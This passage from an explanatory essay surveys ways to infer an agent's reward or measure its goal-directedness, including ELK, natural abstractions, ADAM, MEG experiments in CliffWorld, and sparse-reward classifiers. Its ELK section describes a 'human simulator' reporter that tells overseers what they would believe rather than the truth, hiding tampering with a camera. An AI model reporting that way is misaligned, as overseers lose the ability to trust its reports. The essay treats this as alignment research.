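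People know many of their own preferences, so the information must be somewhere in the brain. But the learner also has to know where to look, and using K(R | M) was supposed to keep this extra information small. Access to the brain could still reduce the number of labels a learner needs, since a researcher could label a pleasure center directly instead of inferring its role from behavior.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences, and such a gap may reveal a bias. This evidence would count against the reward "whatever the person would do", but "whatever the person would approve of" would fit it just as well and is about as short.

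### Honest answers and predicted answers

In a closely related problem, a model of human approval can fit the training data as well as the truth does. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the AI carries out a plan. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake image of it. The forecast video would look fine, even though the predictor's internal state reflects the theft. The researchers want to train another network, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can only train it on cases where humans know the answer.

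Two very different reporters do equally well on those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms and answers truthfully. A human simulator works out what a person would say after seeing the video. The simulator resembles the copying reward because it reproduces the human's answers, including mistakes. If any training labels are wrong, the simulator fits them better than the translator.

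The translator's length may grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the human model. The translator still seems shorter for a simple predictor, because it only has to say where each human concept lies in the predictor, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how humans see the world and draw inferences. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that models the world as rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each added layer makes it harder to define how many people are in the room. They admit that the example isn't very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. But it undermines the assumption that a pointer takes 20 bits, which holds when M stores the concept as a unit. A world model can become more accurate while becoming harder to point into. A predictor that models people well would also let the simulator reuse that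 model, as the copying reward does in the third grid case.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing other properties of the reporter, such as computation time. The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, whereas the simulator has to make its own. But if the training questions require only easy inferences, simulating a human takes a fixed amount of computation, and translating from a predictor with ten trillion variables may take more. The researchers consider this counterexample weaker than the others and leave open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions could defeat it.

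Another proposal is to penalize a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, after the diamond's location. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that a human will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or the human's belief in it is certain can therefore answer earlier than an honest one.

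Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on details of its predictor, such as which variables represent the diamond, and produces nonsense if those details are rearranged. A simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorizing its own predictor and answering nonsense for all others. This adds little length if the predictor has a short description, as a model with many atoms and a few laws would.

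The same idea applies to rewards, although Christiano and colleagues do not discuss this case. R_π and the zero reward make the demonstrated policy optimal whatever the actions do, while the intended reward makes it optimal only in worlds where the demonstrated moves lead to the goal. A learner could therefore penalize a reward for each additional world in which it would explain the demonstrations. But this penalty is easy to avoid. Because M does not count toward a program's length, a short program can use it to add the γV(s′) − V(s) terms from Cao and colleagues' formula to R_π, with some large, simple V. The demonstrated policy then stays optimal in M but usually not in other worlds.

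The last proposal is to compare answers across situations. If the reporter describes tampering when it is obvious but not in a nearly identical case where it is hidden, it is probably simulating a human. A dishonest reporter could learn to give consistent answers, although Christiano and colleagues say their argument that this would be easy is far from conclusive. Christiano estimated a 50 percent chance that some method works in the worst case. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later contest drew 197 proposals. The organizers found a counterexample to each main family of proposals, though some counterexamples needed additional pessimistic assumptions.

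### Whether human values are natural concepts

Those counterexamples only have to be possible, so a typical learner may still have concepts much closer to ours. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) argues that it probably will. He first concedes that prediction alone isn't enough. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but it doesn't identify which molecules make up a tree. A molecular simulation of a person likewise contains their values without identifying where in the simulation those values are.

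Yet neural networks trained for prediction often have a simple internal feature for "tree", such as a single neuron. Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest. The exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no detectable difference a mile away, but a learner can infer something about other trees from the presence of one. A system that can't track every molecule benefits from storing such summaries. Wentworth gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

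He then imagines training such a system on data about what people want. Such data is only a proxy, so if it is precise enough, the learner would do best by modeling the process that produced it. This is the copying problem again, with data collection in place of the demonstrator. He hopes the data will be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the details of the process. He gave that a 10 to 20 percent chance, assuming the simple representation exists, and noted that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

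The grid with a modeled walker has such a window from the first walk to the twelfth, after which the copy becomes the shorter explanation. A better world model can narrow the window by making the copy shorter. Better data can also narrow it if the data shows more of the demonstrator's habits.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth points out that people value things as they appear in their own picture of the world, and some of those things may not exist. Suppose the walker heads for the bottom right corner to keep a ghost company. The reward they have in mind is "1 for comforting the ghost", but no state in an accurate M contains a ghost. "1 for reaching the corner" is short and fits every walk, but it isn't what the walker wants. If the learner adopts the walker's model instead, it can express the intended reward but will make worse predictions. Using K(R* | M) to measure the length of the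 intended reward therefore assumes that the reward has a counterpart in M. This is plausible when the reward is about trees or passengers, but false when it is about ghosts.

Even when the counterpart exists, behavior may not reveal that someone cares about it, as in Wentworth's example of the happiness of people one will never meet or affect. de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that human values have a rational structure that generates some values from others, so a Bayesian model of a person's mind can infer unseen values from known ones as well as from behavior. In the prize room example, a few underlying values might generate all 64 numbers and replace the 640-bit list. That would shorten the intended reward but not the copying reward. The learner would still need a reason to look for values, since predicting the person's next move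 already fits the demonstrations.

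## Requiring the reward to be shorter than the behavior

One reason to look for values is that they can shorten the description of behavior. Listing every move a chess player ever made would take volumes, but knowing that the player wants to win predicts many of them. This suggests another way to use simplicity, in which the learner attributes a reward to someone only if describing the reward takes much less space than describing the behavior directly. Otherwise, the learner concludes that no reward is a good description.

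In Rohin Shah's example of a robot that always twitches, a program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another program could make the same prediction by modeling the world, working out the consequences of every possible movement and picking the best one under a utility function for exactly those twitches, but it would be longer. Because the utility function doesn't make the program shorter, there is no reason to say that the robot wants to twitch.

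"Cheaper" can mean less effort for the observer or fewer bits. If it means less effort, the answer depends on the observer. Someone who knows nothing about software may best predict a laptop's behavior by supposing that it wants things, while a programmer would not. If it means fewer bits, observers who use different programming languages disagree about the number by at most a constant, so most formal versions of the test use bits or probabilities.

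Both degenerate rewards should fail. The constant reward is short, but it doesn't single out any policy, so all of the behavior still has to be described. The copying reward does single out the policy, but its description is as long as the policy's.

### The saving in bits

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines an agent's telos as its behavior complexity, plus a small constant, minus the lowest utility complexity available. Behavior complexity is the length of the shortest program that maps the agent's history of inputs to its next action. Utility complexity is the length of a utility function that the behavior maximizes, plus the number of bits needed to pick out this behavior from all the others that maximize the same function.

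Suppose a walker on the 8×8 grid has a fixed move for each of the 63 non-goal cells, with the 49 ties between right and down settled by coin toss. Listing the moves takes 126 bits. Stating the goal takes 6 bits and picking out this policy from the 2⁴⁹ optimal ones takes 49, so the goal reward needs 55 bits in total and saves 71. The zero reward and the copying reward save nothing, because the zero reward needs 126 bits to pick out the policy and the copying reward needs 126 bits to state.

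The 55-bit total is the length of a two-part code for a policy instead of a record of walks. The learner now specifies the route only once, so the commuter's repeated trips no longer favor the copying reward.

The essay contrasts a machine that maximizes paperclips with a pocket calculator. The machine's behavior is very complex, but its goal is little more than a test for paperclips. The calculator's only plausible goal is to output the right answers, and that goal is as complex as its behavior. The essay places humans somewhere in between. One weakness is that the behavior has to be exactly optimal for the reward. If the walker makes a detour just before the goal, that one habit rules out the goal reward as an explanation.

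### Comparing the agent with everyone who does as well

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a measure without that weakness, called ADAM (algorithmic descriptive agency measure). It is part of a program to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. For a policy π, the score is

g(π) = max over U and ζ of [ min K(π′) − K(U, ζ) ],

where U is a utility function and ζ is the agent's initial beliefs about its environment. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on U, given those beliefs. A high score means that the utility function and beliefs are short, but every policy that does as well is long.

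If the beliefs are known, each candidate utility function can be scored separately. Under the zero reward, every policy, including "always go right", does equally well, so the first term is tiny and the score is zero or less. Under the copying reward, a policy does as well as π only if it makes the same moves, so the first term is about K(π). But the reward also takes about K(π) bits to state, so the score is again about zero or less.

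The minimum also keeps the 49 coin tosses that settled the walker's ties from adding to its score, because a policy with a simple rule for breaking ties reaches the goal just as quickly. Kosoy suggests reading the score as roughly how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to its agency. A detour lets slightly worse policies into the comparison but doesn't disqualify the goal reward.

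A variant measures how rare equally good policies are, instead of how long the shortest one is. It draws policies at random, favoring short programs, and scores a utility function by log(1/q) − K(U, ζ), where q is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as π. The calculation is easier if every sequence of moves is equally likely. For a single 14-move walk, the goal reward then scores 16.3 bits for rarity minus 6 bits for length, or 10.3 bits, the same as its lead over the zero reward under the two-part code. The zero reward (0 − 0) and the listed copy (28 − 28) both score zero.

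### Goal-directedness as predictive power

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction over random guessing:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)) ].

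Here π_β is the maximum entropy planner's policy for the utility function, n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and the expectation is over the situations the agent meets. Because β is set to the value that predicts best, multiplying the utility function by a constant does not change the score.

In their first example, a mouse runs toward a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time and away from it otherwise. The best prediction matches these probabilities and has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so does one that always runs away, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance could fix this.

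The zero reward scores 0 because its best prediction is a random guess. The copying reward gets the highest possible score because it makes the policy uniquely optimal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little.

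| Score in bits | Zero reward | Goal reward | Copying reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on a full policy, with moves listed | 0 | 71 | 0 |
| MEG for one 14-move walk | 0 | 16.3 | 28 |
| MEG minus the length of the reward | 0 | 10.3 | 0 |

Their own remedy is to let the utility function depend only on chosen variables, such as the agent's position, and not on its actions. They mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative. But a reward based on position can still favor each point along the demonstrated route, and their experiments show a milder version of this problem.

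The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4×10 grid where the agent must get from the top left corner to the top right without entering the cliff squares between them. Wind pushes it one extra square toward the cliff 30 percent of the time. The researchers extended the goal from one square to four and computed an optimal policy for each version. They scored each policy against the true reward, and then against the best reward a small neural network could find.

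| Squares in the goal | Score with the true reward | Score with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The true reward's score falls as the goal gets larger, apart from a small rise at the end, because more policies do well by chance. The learned reward keeps a high score because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for only those squares predicts its path better. (In the first row the learned reward should do at least as well as the true one, but the search is not guaranteed to find the best reward.)

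So a learner that used this score to choose a reward would choose one narrower than the reward the agent was built to maximize. If someone blocked the nearest squares, a machine maximizing the narrower reward would have no reason to go to the others. Penalizing longer rewards probably wouldn't help. With four goal squares, the learned reward leads by 16.5 units, or about 24 bits, while naming one square on this grid takes only 5 or 6 bits.

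In another experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. When 10 percent were random, its policy scored 2.4 with the true reward and 26.1 with the learned one. At 50 percent the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90 percent both were below 0.1. The low scores at 90 percent correctly indicate that a nearly random agent has no goal. But the true reward already scores poorly at 10 percent, probably because random moves are just as common beside the cliff as elsewhere, whereas the planner models an agent that avoids serious mistakes more than minor ones.

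### Sparse rewards against random ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid searching for a reward at all. They compare three ways to generate a policy:

- choose its actions at random
- give every state or transition a random reward and find a near-optimal policy
- do the same, but give a noticeable reward to only some states or transitions, and almost nothing to the rest

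A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio between its probabilities under two of these methods. A classifier trained to guess which of the two produced a policy provides an estimate of this ratio. If it gives the sparse method a probability of 80 percent, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The sparse method uses sparseness in place of short description. On the grid, the intended reward is nonzero for only 2 of the 252 moves, the two that arrive at the goal, while the copying reward R_π is nonzero for 63. A policy that only a copying reward can explain is therefore unlikely to come from the sparse method. The zero reward is the sparsest, but it makes all policies equally good, so it can't make one policy more likely than another. Sparseness is an imperfect substitute, since "1 on every white square" is short but not sparse. The ratio also applies to the policy as a whole, so it does not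 identify a reward.

Xu and Rivera first tested the idea on 10,000 random worlds, each with 10 states and 4 actions, one of which always left the agent in place. Classifiers could tell optimal policies from random ones, mainly because random policies stay put more often. But they could not reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, the comparison that depends on simplicity. In worlds with random transitions, 10,000 random rewards produced almost 10,000 different optimal policies, and making the rewards sparser did not make any policy noticeably more common.

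The sparse comparison worked better in Taxi, a game with 500 states. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, which covered 1 percent of the states, and 50 on dense rewards, which covered all of them. Their classifiers learned to separate the two groups, but confidently classified policies trained on the game's real reward as trained on dense rewards. This error matters because the real reward is mostly for delivering a passenger, which is a very clear goal. Xu and Rivera suggest the classifiers failed because a passenger can be delivered only once, whereas agents in the training set could return to a rewarded state repeatedly. They call the results inconclusive.

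They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, correcting either every token or only one random token per sequence. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could still rank models trained on a different set of problems by the number of tokens corrected (one, ten or all). This shows that the type of training leaves a detectable trace, but the trace may have little to do with pursuing a goal.

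### The trouble with short planners

The goal reward saved 71 bits on the grid compared with a list of moves, but a list is rarely the shortest description of a policy. Another description is a program that encodes the goal, runs a planner, and includes the 49 bits that settle the ties. This program is longer than the 55-bit explanation only by the planner, the world model and some connecting code. On a 128×128 grid, the goal reward saves 16,623 bits over a list. If the planner and world model together take 2,000 bits, it saves at most about 2,000 bits over the shortest program, and the saving stays near that limit as the grid grows.

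When the planner p and the world model M come free, as in the rest of the discussion, the saving disappears altogether. For every reward R,

K(p(R, M) | p, M) ≤ K(R | p, M) + c,

which is the earlier bound on the copying reward without the step that turns the policy into a reward. The policy p(R, M) is optimal for R, so it does at least as well as the demonstrated one. It follows that no reward can score more than c bits on Kosoy's measure if all lengths are relative to p and M. The test therefore conflicts with measuring complexity relative to a world model. The more the learner already knows about planning and the world, the less any reward can save.

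ADAM counts the planner's length, and its ideal agent is AIXI, which maximizes expected utility while giving some weight to every computable environment. No program can compute AIXI's policy exactly, so its score is infinite, but programs can approximate it. An approximation for a utility function U, with an accuracy setting n where larger is better, has length of about C + K(U) + K(n), with C for the general algorithm. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The Ackermann function A grows so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, yet describing A(k, k) takes only about log₂ k bits plus a constant. With n = A(1000, 1000), the agent is an extraordinarily good optimizer, but its score for U is at most about C + 10.

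Another utility function might in principle give the same agent a higher score, although it would be odd if that made the measure work. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that some computable policies score nearly their full description length. But to score far above C, a policy has to outperform every short program, however long that program runs. It would need information that no short program can compute, such as which very slow programs eventually stop, and that is a strange requirement for having a goal. By the same reasoning, the paperclip maximizer's behavior is only about as complex as a planner plus a test for paperclips.

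### Charging for the work of planning

Kosoy's answer is to count computation as well as length. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy uses K provisionally and expects to replace it with a measure that reflects limited computing resources. One candidate is a weighted sum of a program's length, the logarithm of its running time, and its memory use. Because the sum uses the logarithm of the time, searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to the sum as storing n bits.

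Suppose a safe has a 40-bit code, and the world model can test a code but does not reveal the right one. The reward "1 when the safe opens" is short and quick to check. A policy that opens the safe on the first try has to either store the code, which takes 40 bits, or search about 2⁴⁰ possibilities, which also counts as 40 bits. The reward therefore saves nearly 40 bits even when the planner and the world model are not counted. The copying reward still saves nothing, because checking whether an action matches the policy requires storing the code or repeating the search.

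This penalty makes little difference on the grid. Finding the best moves takes 14 rounds of comparing 252 moves, or about 3,500 steps, which adds 12 bits. On the 128×128 grid, the penalty adds about 24 bits. A logarithmic penalty gives large savings only when planning is extremely hard compared with checking the result. A penalty for every step would give larger savings on easy problems, but the conclusion would then depend heavily on the size of the penalty per step.

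Armstrong and Mindermann found that penalizing computation time leaves the degenerate pairs of planner and reward among the simplest. That result doesn't contradict Kosoy's answer, because the two make different comparisons. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the whole explanation, which always includes the computation needed to produce the policy. Kosoy's test counts the computation for planning toward the behavior and only the computation for checking toward the reward, so difficult planning helps the reward pass.

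But the test also assumes that the agent is trying to do well on its reward. If the learner could vary that assumption, an agent trying to do badly on −R would show the same saving as one trying to do well on R. Kosoy disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behavior alone cannot reveal a utility function. Her measure can be used to reject contrived utility functions, but it relies on an assumption about rationality that their learner was not allowed to make.

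### Detecting a goal and identifying it

The test works best when there is no goal to find. For example, the candidates could be 64 rewards, each of which is for ending a 14-move walk in a particular cell and takes 6 bits to describe. A random walk from the top left corner ends in the bottom right corner about once in 78,000 attempts. The chance that a random walk scores 10.3 bits or more on any of the 64 rewards is at most about 1 in 1,200.

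The same argument works for any list of rewards written as self-delimiting programs, where no program is the beginning of another. To score n bits on a reward of length k, a random policy must be in the top 2^(−(n+k)) fraction of all policies for that reward. Over all the rewards, these chances add up to at most 2^(−n). A learner that attributes a goal only when the saving is at least 20 bits will therefore attribute one to a random policy less than once in a million times. Kosoy conjectures a similar limit for ADAM, so that a simple program tossing coins would rarely produce an agent with a high score.

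A low score is weaker evidence. One of Grace's two couples is happy to stay in their parked car. The policy "stay" is about as short as a policy can be, so no reward can be much shorter, even though the couple has exactly what it wants. The intended reward can also fail the requirement when a shorter reward passes. In the example with 64 prize rooms, the intended reward includes a list of prize values, which makes it far longer than the walker's policy. The reward "1 for reaching the goal" would score much better, although it leaves out most of what the walker cares about.

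A high score does not determine a single reward, either. Kosoy expects the inferred utility function to be unstable for something like a rock, but more stable for a strongly goal-directed agent. She conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two computable utility functions, the two must agree locally, up to scale and an added constant. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* marks the conjecture as false in that form but leaves open that another version might hold.

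She wants to build an AI that takes a person's policy and pursues the same goals much better than the person does. She points out a difficulty that would remain even if the inference worked. The utility function can presumably be inferred almost perfectly only as the agent's score approaches infinity, but such an agent is already optimal and can't be improved. For a less capable agent, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out the AI's gains from better planning.
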